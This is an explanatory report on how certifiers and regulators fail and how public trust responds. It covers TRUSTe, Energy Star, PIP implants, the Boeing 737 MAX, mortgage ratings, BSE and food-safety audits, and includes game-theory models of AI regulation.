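TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, but admitted that it would itself err towards trusting them. Edelman had named four dubious members. TRUSTe said that two had left, one had appeared on its list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new programme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the former members had held a seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least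 eight, and that their practices had been bad all along.

TRUSTe's objection to SiteAdvisor had merit, because its seal concerned how sites handled personal data and its rules didn't limit how much email a site could send. One of the four sites, Maxmoolah, generated 485 emails a week to a test address, but its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies, so it may have followed TRUSTe's rules exactly. Users could then be right to trust the seal for what TRUSTe had promised but badly wrong to trust it for what they thought it meant.

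Another member, Gratis Internet, broke even the narrower promise by selling the details of 7.2 million users, which its privacy policy ruled out. TRUSTe had cleared the company after complaints in 2004. TRUSTe says it later expelled the company, before New York's attorney general sued.

Later evidence against TRUSTe doesn't depend on SiteAdvisor. The FTC (2015), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that from 2006 to 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. This came to less than $200 per skipped review, while TRUSTe had charged some members up to $7,999 a year.

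### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

Defenders of private certification usually argue that a certifier has little to sell except its reputation. They expect a worthless seal to disappear soon, because if a certifier approves bad products, people will stop believing its certificates and applicants will stop buying them.

TRUSTe's seal lasted for years while its membership apparently got worse. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 61 members in July 1998, 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4%, probably because it covers all members, not just popular sites.) He judged past members by their current behaviour, so the early figures could be too low if bad sites had since closed or reformed. Still, the trend fits his explanation that some users learn slowly. Reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and dubious sites could then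 benefit from it until users noticed.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers a more direct test, comparing 17 audit firms that factories in Gujarat had hired for themselves. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, but a few were close to accurate. The accurate firms' survival is puzzling, since most factories wanted low readings. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy even earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could easily be chance. Factories that hired the more accurate firm were also about five percentage points less likely to face a costly penalty in a given year, compared with an average of 23%.

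Duflo and colleagues think cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. The head of the regulator said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Honest auditors therefore did benefit from their reputation, but only in a small part of the market, where an expert regulator knew who was reliable and could punish factories. Dirty factories had no use for an honest auditor, so among them a reputation for leniency was worth more.

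Reputation should therefore work best when the people relying on a certificate soon learn about wrongful approvals, can trace them to a particular certifier, and care which certifier an applicant uses. A hospital group that buys dozens of AI tools might come close to meeting these conditions. Reputation should fail when any certificate will satisfy the law or the customer, or when harm appears years later and nobody can say what caused it. It also does little to protect against rare disasters, since even a careless certifier can have a clean record. Large certifiers have more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few of them. But they add that recent American experience, presumably with credit ratings before the financial crisis, suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

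### Users who check the regulator's record

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study what would stop regulators from cutting corners. In each round, a user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them properly. Over time, users, developers and regulators copy more successful members of their own group.

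In the basic version, a regulator receives funding *b* whenever a user adopts AI, whether or not it has done its job. Proper regulation costs it *c*, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further *v*. If a share *x* of users trust AI and a share *y* of developers follow the rules, a regulator that does its job properly gains, compared with one that doesn't,

−c − x(1 − y)v.

This is always negative, so regulators learn to do their job less thoroughly. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, however severe the official punishment. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it is better for them than nothing, but if it harms them on balance, nobody adopts AI at all.

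Paying regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch helps only partly. Once regulators enforce the rules, developers comply, which leaves nobody to catch and no bonus to earn. Regulators then stop enforcing, developers become unsafe again, and the cycle repeats.

The third version replaces trusting users with discerning ones, who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding. When all developers comply, it gains

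bx − c

by doing its job. In the published examples, *b* is 4. If all users are discerning and regulation costs 0.5, a good regulator is 3.5 better off than a bad one. Developers also gain from complying, because safety costs them 0.5 and punishment costs 1.5. Discerning users can then keep both regulators and developers honest, even where unsafe AI would be harmful. But if regulation costs 5, a good regulator loses 1 even when every user is discerning, and good regulation collapses. AI evaluation needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power, so Alalawi and colleagues take this case seriously and suggest public money for it.

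The model doesn't include a public in which some people are discerning and others trust blindly, but the same formula gives a rough estimate of how many discerning users are needed. Blind trusters fund good and bad regulators equally, so only the share of discerning users matters, and it must be above c/b. That threshold is 12.5% if regulation costs 0.5 and 75% if it costs 3. When regulation is cheap, a fairly small group of discerning users could protect everyone else.

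These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side has only two choices, and users can't pick between rival AI systems. The regulator's funding depends on adoption, which may be true of a private evaluator that lives on fees but not of an agency with a fixed budget from parliament. Distrust would have to hurt such an agency in some other way, such as through angry voters. The model also assumes that everyone can see a regulator's true record before deciding, without expense or effort.

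Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, drop the last assumption. In their model, users rely on journalists and other commentators, who can investigate at a cost or simply guess. If all users follow their advice, investigating pays when

(chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

Suppose a commentator's guesses are wrong half the time, and the reward and penalty are 1 each. Investigating is worthwhile if it costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5. When rewards and penalties are low, good reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. The formula also implies that a good regulator makes scrutiny less worthwhile. If a commentator who praised the regulator without investigating would be wrong only 5% of the time, investigating would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.1. The regulator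 could then get worse for some time before anyone noticed.

Making checks easier would help, but only if people keep checking. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often, and finds in a similar model that AI companies can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them completely.

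## Certification failures that the public did not see coming

People can go on relying on a certificate for years after it has stopped meaning much. This happened with an American energy label, a European safety certificate for breast implants, the approval of a new airliner and the top credit ratings on mortgage securities. Audits, court rulings and official inquiries later established much of what went wrong. They contain far less about how much people had trusted the certificates beforehand, so in most of these cases we have to infer that trust from what people bought.

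### Energy Star

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that are usually 10% to 25% more efficient than federal law requires. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy run it together. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a seeded test that began in June 2009. Investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a room air cleaner, which the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached, and a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had handled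 the clock's application, and EPA officials confirmed that probably nobody had read the description.

Energy Star passed 15 of the 17 fictitious products it decided on, or 88%. The investigators had made sure that every product met the requirements on paper, so the test shows that Energy Star rarely caught invented data, but not how many of the 40,000 real models used more energy than their makers claimed. That also depends on how often manufacturers lied. Officials replied that they tested some products already on sale and that manufacturers reported one another. GAO did not test those safeguards, although competitors' complaints had led the Department of Energy to act over some LG refrigerators in 2008.

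The results suggest that checking with an independent body would have helped. Only four of the 20 products needed such confirmation. Officials contacted the independent body about two of them and rejected both. For the third, the air cleaner, they accepted an email from the invented company instead, and the fourth was still undecided. Energy Star rejected none of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation.

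Real companies found two of GAO's fake firms on Energy Star's website and asked to buy from them. One company wanted large recurring orders of a power adapter. These buyers apparently took the listing as evidence that a supplier was genuine, and their requests, which came by accident, are GAO's best evidence of trust. Sales of labelled products are weaker evidence, because tax credits and state rebates rewarded people for buying them and federal agencies were often required to buy them. Recognition of the label would be weaker still, since a person can recognise a label and think it is mere marketing.

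The label had existed since 1992, so the weakness may have lasted up to 18 years. GAO found in a follow-up audit that new rules requiring third-party certification had taken effect on 1 January 2011. Neither audit measured whether consumers' trust had changed.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from 2001 to 2010, when it emerged that the company had filled them with cheap industrial silicone not cleared for use in people. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* estimates that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, including 47,000 in the UK. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had issued the implants' European safety certificates.

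TÜV maintains that it only had to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). Courts have disagreed about this for more than a decade. A French court held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2015. The EU's Court of Justice then took a middle position, holding that a certifier has no general duty to monitor devices but must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may break the rules (Wery, *Dispositif médical non conforme*, 2017).

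The argument then turned to whether there had been such signs. French appeal judges found one, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier to fill the implants it was making, and the judges thought TÜV should have noticed. Three months later, a Paris appeals court also found TÜV negligent. Courts elsewhere have mostly sided with TÜV. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) lists more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims, and rejections in Belgium, Italy and Spain. In January 2024, however, another court ordered TÜV to pay more than ten million euros to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British (Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024)). TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal.

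How bad TÜV's record as a certifier looks depends on what it was supposed to do. It may have done most of its job if it only had to inspect procedures. But if its certificate meant that the implants were safe, the certificate was worthless for as long as PIP used the wrong gel. A patient would care about whether the implants were safe, just as users of websites with a TRUSTe seal cared about more than the seal covered.

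The number of women who received the implants shows how many relied on the certificate, but it is very weak evidence that they trusted it. Implants could not be sold in Europe without a certificate, so buying one did not express a preference for TÜV. Most patients had probably never heard of the company and relied on their surgeon. The British review that followed the scandal, as quoted by the law firm Leigh Day, refers to "people who have trusted a cosmetic practitioner to help them".

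According to the January 2024 ruling, the mismatch in PIP's gel orders began in 2002, so TÜV could have noticed it about eight years before the scandal. Doctors did notice that the implants ruptured abnormally often, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021), and the French government ordered a recall in 2010. The lawsuits since then show that thousands of women wanted compensation, but not whether patients in general now trust certified implants less.

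### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. According to Good Morning America, a programme mandated by Congress delegates some of the certification work to the aircraft's manufacturer. Because Boeing's own employees carried out some of the checks, the company could influence certification more directly than if it had been able to choose a more lenient regulator.

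The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It took readings from only one of two sensors on the outside of the plane. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

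The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA too close to the company. Democratic staff wrote it, so the judgements about blame come from one party, but its description of the crashes is based on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules were at fault if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months.

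Two crashes leave little doubt that the FAA passed a deficient design, but they don't provide a miss rate.

Sales are again the only available sign of trust, and they are a weak one because airlines can order a plane years before it is certified. The MAX was Boeing's best-selling jet before the first crash, but Lion Air had ordered 201 of them in November 2011, more than five years before the FAA certified the plane. Such an order shows at most that an airline expected the FAA to approve the MAX and expected the approval to be sound. Ticket sales are even weaker evidence, since many passengers don't know which model they will fly on until they board.

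The first crash came almost 20 months after certification. The fault had appeared on the same plane the day before, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the part that MCAS was moving. The captain did not mention this in the log, so the crew of flight 610 never learned of it. The MAX kept flying until the second crash, more than four months later.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA offices overseeing manufacturers were still understaffed and that delegation still exposed engineers to undue pressure. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, this time because of faulty assembly. Travellers' behaviour reveals little about whether they lost trust in the FAA, because they had no MAX flights to avoid during the grounding, and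 few people choose flights by aircraft model now that it is over.

### AAA ratings on mortgage securities

A credit rating is a prediction of how likely a borrower is to repay. The top rating, AAA, historically meant an expected loss of less than 0.05%. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors rights to the repayments. The investors who were paid first were supposed to be safest, and the rating agencies rated their securities AAA. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of these mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

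Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, reports that rating agencies had since downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007. These figures are shares of approved securities, so they don't give the miss rate, which is the share of bad securities that the agencies approved. A downgrade is also a change of opinion rather than a loss, and some of the downgraded securities may have repaid their holders in full.

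The ratings of 2006 and 2007 are closer to one very large mistake than to a large sample of independent judgements. The rating agencies had little data on how the newer, riskier kinds of mortgage would perform, so they made assumptions. The loans also depended on house prices continuing to rise so that borrowers could refinance. When prices stopped rising, mortgage securities all over the country went bad together.

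Some of the failure was less innocent. The agencies' revenue came from the firms whose securities they rated, and revenue at the three largest agencies doubled between 2002 and 2007. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made its model for mortgage securities stricter in July 2006 but did not apply the change to securities it had already rated, and Moody's did much the same. In 2007 an S&P analyst complained that a bank would not cooperate on one product and added, "Deals likely not to perform." S&P and Moody's both rated the product's top four layers AAA that April and downgraded them six months later.

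This is the only one of the four cases with surveys of trust from before the failure. The Association for Financial Professionals surveyed its members, who manage companies' borrowing and investments, in 2002 and 2004. *CFO* reports that 34% thought the ratings of their own company's debt were inaccurate in 2004, up from 29% in 2002. Yet the association's president told a Senate committee that many members had confidence in the ratings they used for their own investments (Kaitz (2005), in *Statement of James A. Kaitz*).

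This might mean that professionals trusted the ratings only when they could not check them against inside knowledge. A simpler explanation is that finance executives tend to think their own company deserves a better rating. Either way, the respondents were judging ratings in general or ratings of company debt, so their answers may not apply to mortgage securities. They were also experts, so the surveys did not measure how much the wider public, whose pensions were at stake, trusted the ratings.

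Prices also offer some evidence of how much investors trusted the ratings. AAA securities backed by risky mortgages paid more than safer loans did, which suggests that buyers did not trust the rating completely, although they may also have wanted the extra return because the securities were complicated or hard to resell. Sales are weaker evidence, because investors could doubt a rating and still need it under rules that barred some pension funds from buying anything below investment grade and let ratings help determine how much capital a bank had to hold.

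The ratings held for between a few months and about two years. Borrowers' missed payments then showed that the ratings were too high, and the agencies confirmed this with mass downgrades from July 2007. Demand for subprime securities collapsed almost immediately. This is the clearest sign of lost trust in any of the four cases, although investors were also fleeing the housing market.

The agencies' paying customers reacted differently. The Global Treasurer's *Survey Finds Mixed Sentiment for Credit Rating Agencies* (2009) describes a poll of 410 issuers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The issuers thought the crisis had damaged the agencies' reputation but still had a high opinion of their services, and S&P's scores were similar to those from 2007. S&P commissioned the poll, and issuers had less reason than investors to object to generous ratings. Investors' later views are harder to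 establish. The CFA Institute approached 20,379 bond specialists for its *Credit Rating Agency Survey* (2014) but received only 398 valid responses. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported that the industry had avoided reforms, and issuers still pay for most ratings today.

### The four cases side by side

| | Energy Star | PIP implants | Boeing 737 MAX | AAA mortgage ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
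| **What people took the approval to mean** | The product saves energy | The implant is safe | The plane is safe to fly | The investment will almost certainly be repaid |
| **Evidence of trust beforehand** | Orders placed with fake firms | Number of implants sold | Airlines' orders | Surveys of finance professionals, prices |
| **Record** | 15 of 20 invented products approved | Industrial silicone in certified implants | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Over 90% of subprime AAA from 2006–07 cut to junk |
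| **How long the gap lasted** | Up to 18 years | About 8 years | 20 months to the first crash, 24 to the second | Months to about 2 years |
| **Who or what exposed it** | Government auditors | Doctors and French authorities | The crashes, then investigators | Missed payments, then the agencies' downgrades |
| **Trust afterwards** | Not measured by the auditors | Lawsuits, which show little about trust | Hidden by the grounding | Investors stopped buying, issuers' opinion held up |

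The second row is the weakest. Nobody in the first three cases appears to have asked people how much they trusted the certifier to do its particular task, and the surveys of finance professionals did not cover mortgage securities. Calling any of these cases credulous trust is therefore partly an inference. We know people relied on the approvals, but some had no choice, some had doubts and accepted the risk, and many did not know the certifier existed.

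Certification failures went unnoticed longest when the people affected could not see the fault. A household with an inefficient refrigerator pays a slightly higher electricity bill and never learns why, while a plane crash is in the news within hours. Severity made little difference on its own. Ruptured implants did far more harm than inefficient refrigerators and still took years to attract attention. With AI products, people would notice quickly if a chatbot shut down a hospital, but they might never notice if it gave slightly worse medical advice to thousands of patients.

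### Why trust in airlines is different

Passengers who relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX relied on a bad decision, but people who trust scheduled airlines in general are mostly right to. Airlines were carrying more than four billion passengers a year at the time. If both MAX crashes had happened in one year, they would have killed about one in every 12 million passengers. Other crashes add to that figure, but the risk of any one flight was still tiny. The House committee called the second crash extraordinary given two decades of advances in aviation safety.

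People's willingness to fly is also only a proxy for their trust in airlines, since some passengers are terrified and others have no other way to travel. The evidence that airlines deserve trust is much stronger than in the other cases. Crashes are nearly impossible to hide, and official investigators publish their causes. There are also enough flights to measure very small risks. By the rule of three, 30 million flights without a fatal crash would show with 95% confidence that the fatal crash rate is below one in ten million flights.

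Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers, manufacturers and regulators all contributed to this record, and most of the flights in it used designs that had been flying for years. It is therefore much weaker evidence about the safety of a new model. Someone who boarded a MAX in 2018 because flying is safe was reasoning sensibly from the evidence available, but trusted the new plane more than it deserved. In Lee and See's terms, the trust was well calibrated for air travel but lacked specificity.

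### What chosen failures cannot show

We chose these four cases because certification failed in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. They would look the same whether they were the only failures among 1,000 certification schemes or 400 others had failed too. They do show that a certifier can approve very bad products for years while people rely on it, even if the certifier is a government agency or has a century-old reputation.

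These cases can make certification look either worse or better than it is, because they leave out both certifiers that quietly do good work and failures that nobody has discovered. Undiscovered failures could be common wherever harm is hard to see. For example, the certification of PIP's breast implants might still count as a success if doctors had not noticed the ruptures.

Measuring how often certifiers fail requires choosing cases before their outcomes are known, as Medicare did when it sent inspectors back to a sample of hospitals. Of the four cases here, GAO's test of Energy Star comes closest to meeting this requirement, because the investigators counted every application, including those that Energy Star rejected. But GAO tested that programme because people already suspected a problem.

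The cases are equally weak evidence about causes. Applicants paid the certifier in both PIP and the mortgage ratings, but they also pay many certifiers whose approved products cause no scandal. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence on whether this arrangement causes failures, because it compared auditors paid by the firms they audited with auditors who were not.

### Could an attentive citizen have seen the signs?

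The public could have doubted Energy Star well before the covert test. According to GAO's audit, in 2007 the EPA's own inspector general found no evidence that letting manufacturers certify themselves was effective. In October 2008, *Consumer Reports* described lax standards and a reliance on companies to report their competitors. Apparently few people concluded from these reports that the label meant less than it seemed to, since a GAO investigator was still telling ABC News in 2010 that the public had a right to know "what the program is and isn't" (Good Morning America).

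The warning signs about credit ratings were also public, but harder to interpret. Anyone could find out that issuers paid for ratings, and that the agencies had rated the energy company Enron a sound investment until days before its bankruptcy in 2001. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists other warnings, including a surge in risky lending and widespread reports of predatory loans. PIMCO, one of the largest American investment funds, stopped managing new loan-backed deals, partly because the loans were getting worse, and one of its managing directors told an industry conference that the agencies' methods were not strict enough.

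But a citizen could not have concluded from these facts that AAA securities were unsafe without knowing how far losses could spread before they reached the investors who were first in line to be paid. The agencies had better information about this, but the emails and shelved models became public only after the crash. Meanwhile, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve were assuring the public that the subprime trouble would be contained.

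Patients had almost no chance of spotting the problem with PIP's implants. The mismatch in gel orders was in the company's own records, and a surgeon who saw a few ruptures could have attributed them to chance. Someone who read European law might have learned that certifiers had no general duty to test the implants themselves, but even lawyers argued about that for years.

The public could have known that Boeing carried out part of the MAX's certification itself, but not that a single faulty sensor could push the plane's nose down. The first crash was a very visible warning, but it could plausibly be blamed on the airline. Lion Air had been involved in ten earlier accidents, and the EU had banned it for most of the previous decade. A well-informed traveller might have avoided Lion Air and booked a MAX with another airline.

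Warning signs also look more useful in hindsight than they were. Suppose that ten of 200 certifiers will fail badly, and that eight of those ten let applicants do much of their own checking. If 95 of the 190 sound certifiers do the same, a citizen who notices the practice should raise their estimate of the chance of a bad failure only from 5% to about 8%. That may justify asking more questions, but rejecting every certifier that does this would mean rejecting 95 sound ones to avoid eight bad ones.

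However, people could have noticed that nobody was checking the certifiers. Kaitz told the senators in 2005 that the American financial regulator had officially recognised rating agencies for nearly thirty years without ever reviewing whether their ratings remained reliable. An attentive citizen could have seen from this that there was little reason to be sure the ratings were right, though not that they were wrong.

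## How trust in food safety oversight broke and recovered

Britain's experience with "mad cow disease" is better documented than most certification failures. A public inquiry examined what officials knew and what they told people, and the agency now in charge of food safety regularly surveys how much people trust it.

### From reassurance to reversal

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British vets identified in 1986. At first nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The government banned the riskiest tissues from human food, and in 1990 its chief medical officer said beef was safe to eat. His successor repeated this in 1993, when the epidemic was near its peak of 36,771 cattle in a year, according to The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic*.

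On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that exposure to BSE was the best explanation for a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal human brain disease. vCJD had killed three people in 1995, and its total death toll in Britain has stayed below 200.

Before that day, people could not see the officials' record, so they could not base their trust on it. In *HC Deb 15 February 2001 vol 363 cc485-555* (Hansard, 2001), the agriculture minister said that nobody had told the public that some civil servants were worried about human health, though ministers had known this since February 1988. A shopper who bought beef because the chief medical officer called it safe was relying on a sensible source, but had only the government's publicity to judge by.

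The announcement was strong evidence against the officials' reassurances, so people had good reason to stop believing ministers about beef. It was weaker evidence that beef was dangerous. By 1996 the epidemic in cattle was past its peak and the riskiest tissues were banned, so beef was probably safer than it had been when officials were vouching for it. Dorrell called the remaining risk "extremely small", and *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* argues that the media and the public thought the risk was much higher than it was. People who gave up beef in 1996 were therefore mostly avoiding a danger that had passed.

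The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, heard 338 witnesses. It found that officials had not hidden the growing scientific knowledge about BSE, but had never told the public that they had come to see a risk to humans as more likely. It concluded that the government had not deliberately lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* reports that the campaign aimed to prevent panic and protect beef exports.

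The BSE Inquiry's findings were mixed on Norris's criteria of competence, integrity and impartiality. The inquiry cleared the agriculture ministry of favouring farmers over consumers. It judged the safety measures sensible but sometimes late and badly enforced, and it criticised the secrecy.

How far trust fell is also unclear. *Development of strategies for effective communication of food risks and benefits* describes European consumers' confidence after BSE and other food scares as "arguably at an all-time low", which is a judgement rather than a poll result.

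### The Food Standards Agency

The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. It is a government department, but no minister runs it. The trade publication Just Food describes it as a response to the BSE crisis.

The agency's main survey measures how much people trust it "to do its job", which the question defines as making sure that food is safe and is what it says it is. This is more specific than most poll questions about AI. The question goes only to people who know at least a little about the agency. The latest results, in *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026), cover 5,898 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between May and August 2025.

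| | Winter 2022–23 | Mid-2023 | Mid-2024 | Winter 2024–25 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the FSA | 78% | 69% | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Neither trust nor distrust it | 19% | 27% | 26% | 19% | 18% |
| Distrust it | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Confident in the food supply chain | 76% | 68% | 69% | 77% | 77% |
| Confident that the food they buy is safe | 93% | 88% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Concerned about the safety of UK food | 53% | 56% | 52% | 38% | 36% |

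Hardly anyone distrusts the agency. When trust fell in 2023, nearly all the people who stopped trusting it moved to the neutral answer. The 79% counts only the 58% of respondents who knew enough about the agency to be asked, so about 46% of all adults know something about the FSA and trust it.

The dip does not look like a judgement on the agency's work, because confidence in restaurants fell by nine points at the same time and confidence in farmers by four. A failing regulator could cause such a broad fall, but so could anything that made people feel worse about food in general, such as the steep rise in food prices. Confidence then recovered just as broadly.

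The agency's other survey, a monthly tracker, shows no recovery. In June 2026, 63% of people with some knowledge of the agency trusted it, and the figure has barely changed since 2023 (Food Standards Agency, 2026). The larger survey is probably the better guide to the level of trust, because it is an official statistic and researchers have tested whether people understand most of its questions (Food Standards Agency, *Consumer Insights Tracker*, 2024). But the two surveys' estimates of trust differ by 16 points, and only the larger one shows a rise.

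Trust in British food oversight is fairly high, but we can't say how much it has recovered since the BSE crisis, because the main survey began in 2020, more than two decades after the 1996 announcement. The survey also doesn't independently measure how many food hazards the agency misses, so it can't show whether 79% trust is too high or too low.

### Does trust fall faster than it rises?

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He had students rate how much each of 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had much more effect than good news. The only good news with a large effect was that a local board had received legal power to shut the plant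 down.

Slovic gave several reasons. Accidents are easier to notice than long periods of safe operation. People give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more credible. Distrust also keeps people away from experiences that might correct it.

However, the good and bad events in the study were not equally large, since a cover-up is bigger news than a year without accidents. Students' guesses about how they would react may also differ from how people actually react.

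In 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the principle on about 400 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. They report in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* that bad news again had more effect overall. But people with firm views interpreted the news to fit those views, and more of the British public opposed such food than supported it, so existing beliefs could explain much of the asymmetry. Bad news still had more effect among people with intermediate views, which supports a weaker form of the principle.

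Public trust in food safety oversight has not always recovered after falling. In the FSA's main survey, trust fell by nine points between two consecutive waves, stayed low for a year, and then rose by nine points between two later waves. In the US, the share of people confident in the government on food safety fell from about eight in ten to about seven in ten after a large *Salmonella* outbreak in 2007. It was still near that level in 2019, according to Yi's *Trust in Government Assurance of Food Safety Hits Record Low*.

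Even if trust falls faster than it rises, this may be reasonable. Suppose a good inspector misses one contaminated batch in 100 and a bad one misses ten, and you think an inspector is equally likely to be either. Seeing the inspector catch a contaminated batch should raise your estimate of the chance that the inspector is good from 50% to 52%. Seeing the inspector miss one should lower it from 50% to 9%, and it would then take about 24 catches to return to 50%. The asymmetry is a mistake only if people react more strongly than this, or if they hear about every miss and none of the catches.

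### Critical trust

An earlier study, *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2003), suggests that trust and distrust are not simply opposites. Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed British people about the government's handling of five risks, including radioactive waste, mobile phone radiation and genetically modified food. The answers reflected two largely separate attitudes, general trust and scepticism. General trust meant whether people thought the government competent, fair, caring and open. Scepticism included whether they thought it distorted the facts or listened too much to industry.

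A person can score high on both trust and scepticism. Poortinga and Pidgeon call this combination "critical trust", in which people rely on an institution but keep questioning what it tells them. After BSE, this seems healthier than believing every reassurance or none.

Critical trust is an attitude that someone could hold towards a very bad regulator, so it differs from Norris's sceptical trust, which applies only when the institution deserves the trust. The practical value of critical trust depends on whether people's questions lead them to better evidence.

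### A "superior" peanut plant

The American food industry relies heavily on private auditors, and a *Salmonella* outbreak in 2008 and 2009 showed how unreliable a good rating could be. Officials had confirmed 677 cases by March 2009 and estimated that contaminated peanuts from the Peanut Corporation of America had made 22,500 people ill. Nine people are believed to have died. In March 2008, an auditor from the American Institute of Baking (AIB) had rated the company's Georgia plant "SUPERIOR".

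Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the audit. Staff at the plant knew the date in advance. The auditor had less than a day to inspect the plant, which processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry *Salmonella*. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products but did not ask for the results, which had shown *Salmonella* as early as June 2007.

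Other inspectors had also visited the company's plants. The table draws on that investigation and on *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (Alonso-Zaldivar, 2009).

| Inspector | Plant | Who paid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nestlé USA's own staff | Georgia, 2002 | Nestlé, a possible buyer | "Filthy", as a congressman summarised it |
| Nestlé USA's own staff | Texas, 2006 | Nestlé, a possible buyer | Not fit to be a supplier, with at least 50 dead mice |
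| AIB | Georgia, March 2008 | The peanut company | "Superior" |
| AIB | Texas, 2008 | The peanut company | "Superior" |
| NSF Cook & Thurber | Georgia | An insurer | 91 out of 100 |
| State inspectors | Georgia | The state | Only minor problems |

AIB's conflict of interest can't be the whole explanation, because the state's own inspectors and an auditor working for an insurer also passed the Georgia plant. Nestlé's staff may have looked harder because Nestlé would have sold the peanuts under its own name. The plants may also have changed between visits.

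The good ratings themselves did harm. Plant workers told the New York Times that they had not pursued their concerns partly because the audits were so favourable.

*Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain et al., 2013) describes the limits of such audits. An auditor sees a small part of production on one day, compares it with a standard that may not cover the relevant hazard, and depends on what the company chooses to show. In 2007, Veggie Booty, a children's snack, caused a *Salmonella* outbreak even though its manufacturer had an "excellent" audit rating. The audit had not covered the supplier of the contaminated spices. An auditor also can't demand records or close a plant, and doesn't have to report even a failed audit to the government.

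Art Davis defends the auditors in *A misunderstanding of third-party audits*, arguing that audits began as a way to teach companies to improve, depend on the company's honesty, and were not designed to uncover fraud. The peanut company cleaned up before the audit, and its customers had apparently not required auditors to review test results.

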